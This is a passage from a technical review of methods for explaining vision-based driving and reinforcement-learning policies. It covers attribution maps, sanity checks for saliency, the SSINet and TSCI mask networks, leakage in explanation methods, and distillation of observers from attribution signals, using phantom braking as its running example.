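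The map also relies on feature activity, and in the example scene from *Driving the Wrong Way*, the most active features were not always the most influential. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* reports that by 2020 PilotNet produced a trajectory, so repeating the shift test would require comparing whole paths.

### Removing attention regions one at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested regions individually. Their steering network has attention built in. For every frame, it spreads weights that add up to one over a grid of 200 cells, and these weights determine how much each cell's features count. The weights also serve as a heat map, but a high weight doesn't guarantee an effect on the steering. For example, the network may give weight to bushes in a place where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore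 filtered the map:

1. Draw 500 random points from the heat map, with more points where the weights are high.
2. Group points that lie close together, and draw an outline around each group.
3. Black out the pixels inside one outline and run the network again.
4. Keep the region if this affects the prediction, and otherwise delete it from the map.

The researchers used about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. About seven hours came from the company Comma.ai, eight from Udacity and one from a Hyundai research centre. The filter discarded 62% of the regions in the Comma.ai data and 58% in the Hyundai data, but the researchers did not report a figure for Udacity. Adding attention did not make the network noticeably worse at steering. On Comma.ai's test data, its average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

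On these figures, more than half of the highlighted regions had no significant effect on the steering. The exact share depends on how large an effect a region needed to be kept, which Kim and Canny do not specify. They also describe the test sometimes as a change in the network's output and sometimes as a loss of accuracy against the human driver's steering. This difference matters for phantom braking, where a shadow, for example, makes a car brake when no human would. Removing the shadow makes the policy more accurate, so a filter that keeps only regions whose removal reduces accuracy would discard the cause of the braking.

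Testing one region at a time also misses regions that can substitute for each other, as in the example with shadow and glare. If either lane marking is enough to steer by, the filter can discard both. Blacking out pixels may cause the opposite error, where the filter keeps a region that doesn't affect the steering, because a network trained without black patches on the road may react to the patch itself.

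### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some attribution maps look convincing even though they have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular attribution methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests and ran them on image classifiers. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the saliency map after each layer. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

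Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, failed for the same reason.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the bird in one test image was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients map, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. People who compare such maps by eye, as in the *TuringPAI* comparison of two planners, could therefore miss a large difference between two networks.

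PilotNet's map would fail part of the weight test because it uses only the convolutional layers. Randomising the three later layers, which turn features into a steering command, would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the weight test depend on the images. The researchers made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the test. The earlier failure may therefore be due as much to the test images as to the method. Researchers still use the weight test, for example on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but a pass only shows that the map depends on the weights. Researchers have to change the highlighted object to find out whether it affects the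 output in the way people think.

### Changing the game behind the picture

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked attribution signals from agents that had learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. They first reviewed how other researchers used saliency maps, the heat maps that attribution methods produce, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experiments.

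Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a gap in the wall, so people concluded that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. The researchers moved the bricks sideways by editing the game's state, which kept the screen realistic. They reasoned that if the claim were right, the highlight should follow the tunnel. Instead, it was weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. However, they measured the highlight and not where the paddle went, so the agent might still have been aiming at the tunnel.

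In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The researchers altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less in every case, by different amounts, yet the highlight on the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, which few people would have suspected, but it showed almost nothing about how the agent used it.

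A third hypothesis, based on watching the maps, was that enemies get brighter as they approach the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness.

These results come from two games and one type of agent, but the advice Atrey and colleagues draw from them seems right for driving too. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them with interventions. If the map for the braking car highlights the shadow, the engineer still has to run the policy with the shadow moved, lightened and removed.

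### Attribution for recent driving models

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* extends perturbation to planners that take six camera images and output a trajectory. The method gives a set of image regions S two scores, where y is the trajectory for the full input. The "keep" score, −‖y(S only) − y‖, is close to zero when S alone produces nearly the same trajectory. The "remove" score, ‖y(without S) − y‖, is large when removing S changes the trajectory a lot. Using both scores helps when either of two regions is enough to cause the same behavior. In the shadow-and-glare example, removing the shadow changes nothing, but keeping only the shadow reproduces the full braking.

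The researchers tested the method on three planners. One check deletes regions in order of importance and measures how much of the original plan remains, so a lower score is better. On the planner BridgeAD, the method scored 0.210, compared with 0.424 for RISE, which masks regions at random, and 0.151 for a much slower full search. The check probably favours the new method and the full search, because both select regions using the same kind of masking as the check. The new method takes 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample, depending on the planner, which is far too slow for use in a moving car.

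The study then used the maps to predict danger, based on how concentrated the scores were in a few regions or cameras. On recorded scenes, these statistics predicted with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) whether the planned path would overlap an obstacle. Statistics about the layout of objects reached only 0.55 to 0.64. But maps from RISE, which did worse on the deletion check, still reached 0.67, so a map can be a useful warning signal even if it doesn't accurately explain the planner's output.

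Shi, Li and colleagues tested attribution maps for a vision model that chooses between going forward, braking and turning. When they greyed out suspicious regions that other attribution methods had highlighted, the score for the chosen action barely fell and sometimes rose, so those maps failed the test. Their own method did better on most measures, but on the lane-change model, its scores for removed features correlated at less than 0.7 with the actual change in output.

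A policy's attention weights also depend on the reward used to train it. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compares three reinforcement-learning agents that have the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The basic reward penalises only collisions, leaving the road, and running red lights. The minimal reward adds incentives to follow the planned route. The complete reward also covers comfort and speed limits, and includes a penalty that grows as a collision gets closer.

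| Reward | Attention on the GPS route | Attention on road geometry | Scenes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.1% | 63.2% | 3 |
| Minimal | 33.5% | 42.7% | 50 |
| Complete | 16.4% | 52.1% | 50 |

The figures for the basic reward are unreliable because they come from three scenes, two of which ended early in crashes. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say attention on the route follows the navigation reward. This is consistent with the low figure for the basic agent, but the minimal and complete rewards contain the same navigation terms, so something else must explain the difference between their figures. The researchers suggest that the collision penalty draws attention away from the route. Since they studied one trained agent per reward, chance differences in training could also contribute.

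An agent trained with the complete reward was also reportedly more vigilant than the minimal agent. In 16 of 26 scenes, it gave more attention to other road users during calm stretches, by 151% on average. That average excludes the other ten scenes, where the gap was absent or reversed. The two agents also drove differently, so they weren't always responding to the same situation.

The results of Benabdelouahad and colleagues matter for anyone who trains an observer on attention weights, even though the researchers do not claim that attention explains the agents' decisions. Their three types of agent had nearly the same accuracy, between 96.7% and 97.4%. If a manufacturer changes the reward in a software update, the policy could therefore perform about as well as before while its attention shifts considerably, and the old observer would be out of date.

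### What an observer inherits from a wrong signal

An observer trained on attribution scores will reproduce some of their errors. Random noise, such as bright specks that land in different places in each frame, should largely average out over many examples, but systematic errors remain because reproducing them lowers the observer's training loss. If the signal comes from Guided Backpropagation and mostly follows edges, the observer learns to find edges. If it comes from unfiltered attention weights like Kim and Canny's, the observer learns to highlight many regions that hardly affect the steering.

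Errors in the small network's predictions can be harder to notice after training. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, the gradient calculation that supplies the training targets does not run when the car drives, so the system has nothing to compare them with.

Training a copy can also add errors that the original signal did not have. Letzgus and colleagues warn that a network retrained on too narrow a dataset may match the original's predictions for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The copy may also lose a Clever Hans effect that the original has, which would hide the fault the engineer is looking for.

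In the shadow-and-glare example, removing one part at a time gave both the shadow and the glare a score of zero. An observer trained on those scores would treat both as irrelevant. If the two appeared together in every phantom braking event in the log, more recordings would only reinforce the mistake. The engineer could expose it by rendering a single frame without either, because the policy would no longer brake.

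## Networks trained to mask what the policy does not need

A mask network learns to black out as much of each image as it can while leaving the policy's action nearly unchanged. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a mask network called SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network) and tested it on a simulated self-driving car. Once trained, a mask network needs only one pass per new frame.

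### How SSINet learns a mask

For an image x, SSINet outputs a mask m(x) with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves a pixel unchanged where the value is 1 and turns it black where the value is 0. The policy π then runs on the masked image, so the observer is

g(x) = π(m(x) ⊙ x),

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

The masked policy should act like the original, so the loss includes the squared difference between their actions. This term alone is useless because a mask of all ones makes it zero. The mask should also be small, so the loss includes the sum of its values, written ‖m(x)‖₁. With this term alone, the best mask would be entirely black. SSINet's loss combines the two, with a weight α on the size of the mask:

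L = Σᵢ ( ½‖π(m(xᵢ) ⊙ xᵢ) − π(xᵢ)‖² + α‖m(xᵢ)‖₁ ).

Dimming one pixel by a small amount δ lowers the brightness penalty by αδ, so a pixel stays bright only if dimming it would add more than that to the action error. When the two actions match exactly, the squared error is at its minimum and its slope is zero, so a little dimming adds almost nothing to the error and always lowers the loss. The loss is therefore lowest for masks that change the policy's action slightly, even when a perfect match is available.

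Shi and colleagues first trained the driving policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and recorded 50,000 images and the policy's action for each. They then froze the policy and trained the mask network on these pairs for 30 passes, with α set to 0.04.

The mask network has an encoder, which condenses the image into features, and a decoder, which turns those features into a mask. It reuses the policy's encoder with frozen weights, so the second stage trains only the decoder. Reusing the encoder speeds up training and reduces overfitting, but the engineer needs access to the policy's weights.

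Using a separate encoder would not entirely remove the need for access to the policy. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues trained a mask network with its own weights to explain an image classifier. Training required gradients through the classifier, although the finished network works without the classifier.

### What changing the penalty shows

Shi and colleagues retrained SSINet with different values of α on Duckietown, a simulated toy town with lane markings. As α rose, the bright areas shrank towards the inner sides of the yellow centre line and the white edge line. Nearby stretches of line stayed bright at higher values of α than distant ones. The researchers treat the order in which regions disappear as a ranking of their importance.

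This ranking also depends on area because the penalty counts pixels. A broad shadow has to affect the action more than a narrow lane line does to stay unmasked at the same α. The mask can also omit a cause that has a substitute. In the earlier example, where shadow or glare alone causes full braking, the mask with the lowest penalty keeps whichever covers fewer pixels and blacks out the other.

Shadows are also a problem because a blacked-out shadow is still dark. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem with the Atari game Tennis, where one of the relevant features was black, and fixed it by adding a small value to every pixel. That would probably not be enough for phantom braking. If a policy brakes for a dark band across the lane, blacking out the band makes it even darker. The policy may brake just as hard, so the mask can hide the shadow without changing how the policy acts. The engineer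 would need a mask network that replaces hidden regions with sunlit road.

### Higher scores than the original policy

The Duckietown policy receives a colour image of 120 by 160 pixels and outputs a speed and a steering angle. Its reward is higher when the car is near the centre of the right lane and points along it. Shi and colleagues trained the policy on a simple map called *empty*, then tested it on ten maps. These covered five routes, each in one version with a plain grassy background and another with a city background of buildings, trees and vehicles.

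On each map, the researchers ran 15 episodes with the original policy and 15 with the masked one, and compared the average return, or total reward per episode. The masked policy did better on nine maps. The exception was *S-turn-city*, which has difficult bends and a busy background.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep the information relevant to the task and filter out the rest. The result supports the narrower claim that the masked image contains enough information to drive well. If the two policies were equally good, the masked one would win on nine or more maps out of ten only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real, at least for this policy and this mask network. SSINet was trained to reproduce the policy's actions, but identical actions from the same starting points would have earned identical returns. The masked policy was therefore probably driving differently.

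The two policies chose almost the same actions on recorded frames. Small differences may have built up during the drive, or the actions may have diverged more in unfamiliar places. One likely reason for the higher scores is that the mask removed things in the background that the original policy reacted badly to.

A mask that corrects the policy's errors would improve the driving but hide what caused those errors. If roadside trees make the policy drift, for example, blacking out the trees stops the drift, and the mask shows only sensible lane lines. A mask that removed the cause of phantom braking would likewise stop the braking and raise the return. To detect such a correction, the engineer would have to compare the actions of the masked and original policies at the moments when the original went wrong.

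Shi and colleagues examined some failures on *S-turn-city* and *zigzag-city*, where the car got stuck at a left turn surrounded by grass and a lake, which it had never met in training. The mask gradually moved from the white edge line to the grass and the lake, and they attribute the failure to this "attention shift". However, the scene may also have been new to the decoder, so the mask could have gone wrong independently of the policy. Rerunning the unmasked policy with the lake replaced by plain ground would help separate these explanations.

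### Comparisons with other maps and with human expectations

Shi and colleagues compared SSINet with a gradient method and a perturbation method on three Atari games. For each method, they trained new policies that could use only the pixels that method's masks kept, and averaged the returns over five training runs.

| Source of the masks | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
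| Perturbation | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient | 820 | 836 | 298 |

SSINet's masks clearly preserved more of what a player needs. But the policies in this test were newly trained, and they may use the remaining pixels differently from the policy SSINet was meant to explain. The test also favours SSINet because, unlike the other two methods, it was trained to keep enough of the image for a policy to act on.

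In a second analysis, using Duckietown, the researchers marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the "true" features, because these matched the reward and how people drive. They then changed α to produce masks of varying quality for one policy, and measured the share of the true features that each mask network kept and the share of the background that it removed.

The researchers used R², which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely these shares tracked the masked policy's return on four maps. R² was between 0.27 and 0.55 for the share of features kept and below 0.09 for the share of background removed. The product of the two shares predicted return better, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.76. The masked policy therefore tended to drive better when the mask kept the lines and removed most of the rest. However, the measure depends on what the researchers expected the policy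 to use. If a policy steered by the edge of the grass, an accurate mask would score badly.

### Masks over time

A single frame does not show how fast another car is approaching, so many policies receive several recent frames at once or have a memory. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends SSINet to such policies. Its method, TSCI, produces a mask for each of the last four frames.

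It is based on Granger causality, an idea from economics that a cause should help to predict its effects. Shi and colleagues adapt this by counting a feature as a cause of a sequence of actions if the policy chooses better actions with the feature than without it. "Better" means closer to the optimal action a*, which nobody knows. The researchers get around this with the triangle inequality, where d is the distance between two actions:

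d(a*, a_masked) − d(a*, a_full) ≤ d(a_masked, a_full).

The left side is the harm done by masking, and the right side is the change in the policy's action, which the researchers can compute. If the right side is zero, masking does no harm. TSCI therefore minimises the sum of this change over an episode, giving later steps less weight. It also rewards small masks and, when the policy's estimate of future reward is available, penalises changes in that estimate.

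For phantom braking, the training loss is better than the original definition it replaces. Under that definition, a shadow that triggers needless braking would not count as a cause, because it makes the car's actions worse. It would count under the training loss, because removing the shadow changes what the policy does.

For a policy without memory, TSCI's loss is close to SSINet's. Each term in TSCI's sum over an episode depends only on the frames the policy receives at that step, so summing mainly changes how the steps are weighted. The sum matters more for a policy with memory, because masking something now can change an action several steps later.

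Shi and colleagues trained TSCI on 10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps each, again with the policy's own encoder. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the masks highlighted other cars mostly in the two latest frames. New policies trained on the pixels TSCI kept scored 2,903 in Enduro and 2,517 in Seaquest, compared with 2,369 and 2,085 for SARFA, a more recent perturbation method.

The researchers also trained the same network with two objectives that treat each step separately. With all three objectives, the masked policy's average return was at least as high as the original's, but TSCI's actions stayed closer to the original's during play. That closer match is better evidence for TSCI than the returns, which did not distinguish the three objectives.

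In another experiment, the researchers hid parts of different input frames and measured the unchanged policy's return. Hiding parts of any one of the three older frames made little difference, while hiding parts of the latest frame lowered the return more. The return nearly collapsed when they altered the last three frames or all four, but held up much better when they altered only the three older frames. These results support the masks' emphasis on recent frames, and they don't depend on the mask network being right.

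There is little evidence from driving, because Shi and colleagues show TSCI's masks for Duckietown but report measurements only for Atari games.

### Masked images are unfamiliar to the policy

As in Kim and Canny's test, the policy may react to the blacked-out areas themselves, and SSINet blacks out most of the image. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that masking an existing model's input this way violates the basic machine learning assumption that a model's inputs will resemble its training data.

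Stalder and colleagues found that their classifier gave fairly high scores to every class when its input was completely black. A driving policy must also output an action when given a black image. If that action is to drive straight ahead, SSINet can leave the mask empty on every straight road, even if the policy normally uses the lane lines there.

The policy drove well on masked images on most of the ten maps, which suggests that black regions did not generally disrupt its driving. But a mask around a lane line leaves a bright strip on a black road, so the policy might be following the outline of the mask rather than what is inside it.

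Stalder and colleagues also train the mask so that the classifier is as uncertain as possible when it receives only the part of the image that the mask hides. This helps with substitutes, because if a mask keeps the glare and hides the shadow, the hidden part still makes the policy brake, so the mask has to grow to include both. A steering angle has no obvious equivalent of an uncertain class, though, so someone would have to choose a neutral action for comparison. The method also still runs the model on masked images, so it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar input.

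### A mask can carry a message

Jethani and colleagues demonstrate a different failure in L2X, a method that jointly trains one network to select pixels from an image and another to predict the label from those pixels. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

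This is leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of methods that explain models by removing inputs, covers L2X and a similar method called INVASE. It attributes the same flaw to training the two networks together.

SSINet is less exposed to this problem because its policy is frozen and can't learn a code. Its decoder could still find patterns of dimmed pixels that push the policy towards the right action. The decoder has enough information to do this because it receives the same encoder features that the policy uses to compute its action. The ten-map test would not reveal the problem because a policy steered by such patterns could drive well.

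The Atari comparison is more open to doubt because it used new policies trained on the masked images. Jethani and colleagues warn that a newly trained model can learn to use information encoded in the masks themselves, so some of SSINet's advantage in those games could come from the shapes of its masks.

Jethani and colleagues propose checking explanations with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because these masks are random, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from the mask itself. L2X's accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, which is about chance. They also propose REAL-X, which trains the selector using a predictor trained only on randomly masked images. REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists who compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays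 almost always ranked REAL-X first among four methods.

For driving, the evaluator would need training on images with whole patches missing, because a shadow is still easy to recognise when random single pixels are hidden. The evaluator would also be another model trained to imitate the policy. This avoids running the policy on unfamiliar masked images, but passing the evaluator's test would only show that a mask works for the imitation.

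### Matching actions or rewards

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to SSINet's goal of matching actions. They argue that reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward, and slightly different steering angles can earn the same reward. A mask that preserves the exact angle may therefore highlight features that the policy doesn't need.

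They tested this in Duckietown, where a mask trained by SSINet's method highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. They deleted each line from the simulator in turn and measured the unmasked policy's return over 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line made little difference, removing the left line lowered the return slightly, and removing the right line lowered it sharply. The yellow line's small effect also casts doubt on the hand-marked features in the SSINet analysis, which included the centre line, though the two papers studied different trained policies.

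Yang and colleagues then trained a policy on roads with no yellow line. The action-matching mask still highlighted the yellow line, which they take as proof that the highlight is irrelevant. That conclusion seems too strong. A policy can react to a line that was absent from its training, perhaps because the line resembles the white ones. To settle this, they would need to compare the policy's actions with and without the yellow line.

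RL-in-RL trains a mask network so that the masked policy gets the same reward as the original. It uses reinforcement learning because gradients can't be computed through the simulator's reward. The resulting masks mostly highlighted the right white line, which agrees with the deletion test. When the same training procedure was used to match actions instead of reward, the masks highlighted the yellow line again, so the difference came from the training goal and not the procedure.

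A mask trained to match the original policy's rewards can remove details that an engineer needs to investigate a fault. Yang and colleagues found that the yellow line helped the masked policy reproduce the original's actions, though it barely affected the return. If a shadow makes a car swerve slightly within its lane without reducing its reward, RL-in-RL could leave out the shadow, while SSINet's training would favor keeping it. RL-in-RL also needs a reward function, which a policy trained to copy human drivers may not have.

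## Using attribution signals to train the observer

A mask network learns its map by trial and error against the policy's actions. An engineer who already has attribution scores for the policy can use them to train an observer instead. She can give the observer only the highest-scoring features, or train it so that its attributions match the policy's. To get explanations in words, she can align a sentence-writing network's attention with the policy's. She can also give the observer each frame's attribution map as an extra input, but this can produce an excellent fit for the wrong reason. Faults in the maps carry over in all four approaches.

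### Selecting the observer's inputs

A readable observer can use only a few inputs, and attribution scores are one way to choose them. The engineer scores every feature in every recorded frame, averages the absolute values of each feature's scores, and keeps the highest-ranked features. The engineer then trains a tree or similar model on only those features.

Cui and colleagues combined SHAP scores with a random forest to explain a policy that follows the vehicle ahead. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. It usually fits better than a single tree but has too many branches for a person to follow, so the explanation depends largely on the SHAP scores.

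Averaging attribution scores over frames works for a task like vehicle following, where the same few quantities, such as the gap and the closing speed, matter nearly all the time, but it can hide the cause of phantom braking. Suppose the gap changes the braking by 0.5 m/s² in every frame, while a shadow adds 4 m/s² in one frame out of a thousand. The average scores are 0.5 for the gap and 0.004 for the shadow, so the shadow ranks near the bottom and is left out of the observer's inputs. To avoid this, the engineer can rank the features separately for the frames with unexplained braking.

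### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Distillation trains a "student" network to copy a "teacher". *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) points out that the usual loss only makes the two networks' outputs match on the training samples, so their gradients can still differ. An observer can therefore agree with the policy on every recorded frame and still respond differently to a small change in the image.

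One remedy is to add an attribution error to the output error:

L = Σᵢ ( ‖g(xᵢ) − π(xᵢ)‖² + λ D(A_g(xᵢ), A_π(xᵢ)) ).

A_π(x) is the policy's attribution map for a frame x, A_g(x) is the map that the same method produces for the observer, D measures the distance between them, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets in training. With λ = 0, training is plain imitation. If λ is very large, the observer may match the policy's maps while its outputs differ from the policy's.

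To train with this loss, the engineer runs the policy on each frame and stores its output and attribution map. She then runs the observer on the same frame, computes its map, and adjusts its weights to reduce the combined error. Adjusting the weights requires differentiating the observer's map with respect to them, which works for gradient and GradCAM maps in a neural network. It doesn't work for a decision tree, whose output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

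*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) used the simplest attribution signal, the gradient. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their slopes as well as their values.

The earlier example with shadow and glare shows what the slopes add. The policy's braking is 4 × min(1, shadow + glare). Suppose shadow and glare are either both absent or both at full strength in every recorded frame. An observer that computes 4 × min(1, 2 × glare) ignores the shadow but matches the policy's output in every frame. When both are at full strength, the slopes also match, because they are all zero. When both are absent, however, the policy's slope is 4 for shadow and 4 for glare, while the observer's slopes are 0 and 8. The gradient term therefore penalises the observer on these frames, even though the car did not brake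 in them.

This works because the example policy starts to respond as soon as a faint shadow appears. If a real policy doesn't respond to shadows until they reach a certain darkness, its gradient with respect to shadows will be zero on a clear road, and the loss won't reflect the difference.

Gradients also reduce the amount of data needed. It takes d + 1 output values to determine a linear function of d inputs, but only one if the gradient is also known. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, which gives some intuition for why gradients help them too, although Czarnecki and colleagues note that the calculation does not carry over directly.

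For a policy with many outputs, such as a planned trajectory, every output has its own gradient. Comparing all of them is expensive, so Czarnecki and colleagues project the outputs onto a random direction v and compare the gradient of that one number. In their policy experiment, where the output is a probability for each action, the loss was

D_KL(g(x) ‖ π(x)) + λ E_v ‖∇ₓ⟨log π(x), v⟩ − ∇ₓ⟨log g(x), v⟩‖.

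D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and E_v is the average over random directions. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* says that this can still take a lot of computation, especially for language models with large vocabularies. This is less of a problem for driving, because a trajectory has far fewer outputs than a vocabulary has words.

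The researchers recorded 100,000 frames per game from reinforcement-learning agents playing Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained a smaller network to copy the agent on some of these frames and tested it on frames from other episodes. Copies trained with gradients matched the agents more closely, both in the most probable action and in the overall action probabilities, and gradients helped most when training data was scarce. The difference was small in Pong, where the agent has no preference between actions while the ball is far away. The researchers compared the networks only on recorded frames, so it is unknown whether the better copies also play more like the agents.

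Sobolev training can also do worse than ordinary training. In a separate test on mathematical functions, this happened on Ackley's function, a surface covered in small bumps, until there was enough data. On such a surface, the slope at one point is little help in predicting the height a short distance away. A driving policy that reacts erratically to individual pixels could cause the same problem.

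Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of inputs, some network exactly matches any chosen outputs and gradients. A perfect match on the training frames is therefore no evidence that the maps are right. Over a continuous range of inputs, however, they prove that no smooth function can come arbitrarily close to both the target outputs and the target gradients unless those gradients are the true slopes of the outputs. If the observer's output error on held-out frames rises as the engineer raises λ, the maps may be at fault, although the observer may also be too small.

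### How much a gradient gives away

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) calculates how much gradients can reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. In the extreme case, a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every input, so one gradient query reveals the whole model.

Their main result concerns a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. The network has roughly d × h weights. An output query returns one number, while a gradient query returns d numbers. With gradient queries, their algorithm recovers the function exactly, with high probability, using a number of queries proportional to h log h. Output queries alone require a number at least proportional to d × h, so gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of about d.

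The algorithm relies on the fact that the gradient is constant until one of the units switches on or off:

1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Use binary search to find two very close points on the line with different gradients.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign.
4. Repeat until all h units are known, then query the outputs at chosen points and solve a set of linear equations for the signs.

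Each Duckietown camera image contains 57,600 numbers, so observing gradients would greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a policy of this form. Real driving networks have many more layers, and Milli and colleagues left the theory for deeper networks open. But they found that fitting a model to observed gradients cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude on two standard image datasets, even when they did not know what kind of model they were copying.

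An engineer who can only query outputs doesn't get this saving. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest estimating a black box's gradients by slightly changing each input in turn, but that takes 57,600 extra runs for one Duckietown frame. Manufacturers also have a reason to withhold gradients. Milli and colleagues warn that a company effectively gives away its model if it offers gradients through a public interface.

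### Matching maps in image classification

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, applied the combined loss to image classifiers, with maps in place of raw gradients. Their method, explanation-enhanced distillation, adds this term to the usual distillation loss:

λ × (1 − cosine similarity of the teacher's map and the student's map).

Both maps explain the class that the teacher predicted. The researchers used GradCAM for standard networks. For B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret, they used the model's built-in explanations.

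In one experiment, a smaller network learned to copy a larger one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes. The table shows how often the two predicted the same class for test images.

| Training images per class | Outputs only | Outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 81.2% | 81.6% |

The maps helped most when there were few images, and hardly at all with the full dataset. An engineer with millions of ordinary frames would probably see little improvement in overall fit. The top row is more relevant to phantom braking, where she may have only a few dozen examples.

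A second experiment tested whether the student had learned to use the same part of the picture as the teacher. The task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in the training images the background was almost enough to tell them apart. Earlier training had steered the teacher towards using the bird instead. The researchers then tested students on images with the opposite combinations, such as a waterbird on land. A student that used only the background would get all of these wrong.

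Across four student architectures, training on the maps as well as the outputs, rather than on outputs alone, raised accuracy on the reversed images from 20.5–27.5% to 32.2–37.8% and agreement with the teacher from 55.5–59.0% to 64.4–68.7%. These students still got most of the reversed images wrong, although Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say their method ensures that students are right for the right reasons. Because there were only two classes, the accuracy and agreement figures imply that the teacher itself misclassified at least 35% of the images. For another student, longer training and blended training images improved the results further.

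Cosine similarity compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength. If a policy brakes hard for a shadow and the observer barely slows down, their maps could still count as identical. The output term should expose this difference, but only if the training data includes such shadows. The gradient distance in Sobolev training does account for strength.

Computing the teacher's map again for every altered copy of an image is slow, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried storing one map per image and cropping or flipping it together with the image. With 50 images per class, this still raised agreement between another pair of networks from 35.7% to 41.7%.

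However, stored maps can teach the student something that isn't true of the teacher. The researchers trained a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches 16 pixels wide, to copy a convolutional network. They then shifted the test images a few pixels at a time and measured how much the explanations changed. When the student was trained on outputs alone, its explanations varied in a cycle of 16 pixels. When it was trained with maps recomputed for each crop, they varied in a cycle of 4 pixels, like the teacher's. With stored maps, they hardly varied, because cropping a stored map moves it exactly as far as the image. An engineer who shifts or mirrors camera frames to get more training data should therefore rerun the policy on each new frame, particularly because a mirrored road needs the opposite steering.

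Attribution maps can also score groups of features instead of single pixels. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) use teachers that explain their predictions by groups of features, and report that students trained on these explanations can substantially outperform ordinary students of similar complexity. For a driving policy, a group could be a whole vehicle or a stretch of road, and its score would be easier for a person to check than thousands of pixel scores.

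In all these methods, the same computation in the observer should produce both the map and the action. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that trained a separate network to imitate the teacher's explanations. A separate network can reproduce the teacher's map even if the observer's action depends on something else. Even when one computation produces both, matching maps are weaker evidence that the observer and teacher act for the same reasons if the observer was trained to match the teacher's maps.

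### Aligning attention with written explanations

Passengers would probably prefer a spoken explanation to a heat map. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a driving network with built-in attention to predict acceleration and changes of course from dashcam video. They then froze that network and trained a second one to describe what the car was doing and why, for example that it was stopping because the light was red.

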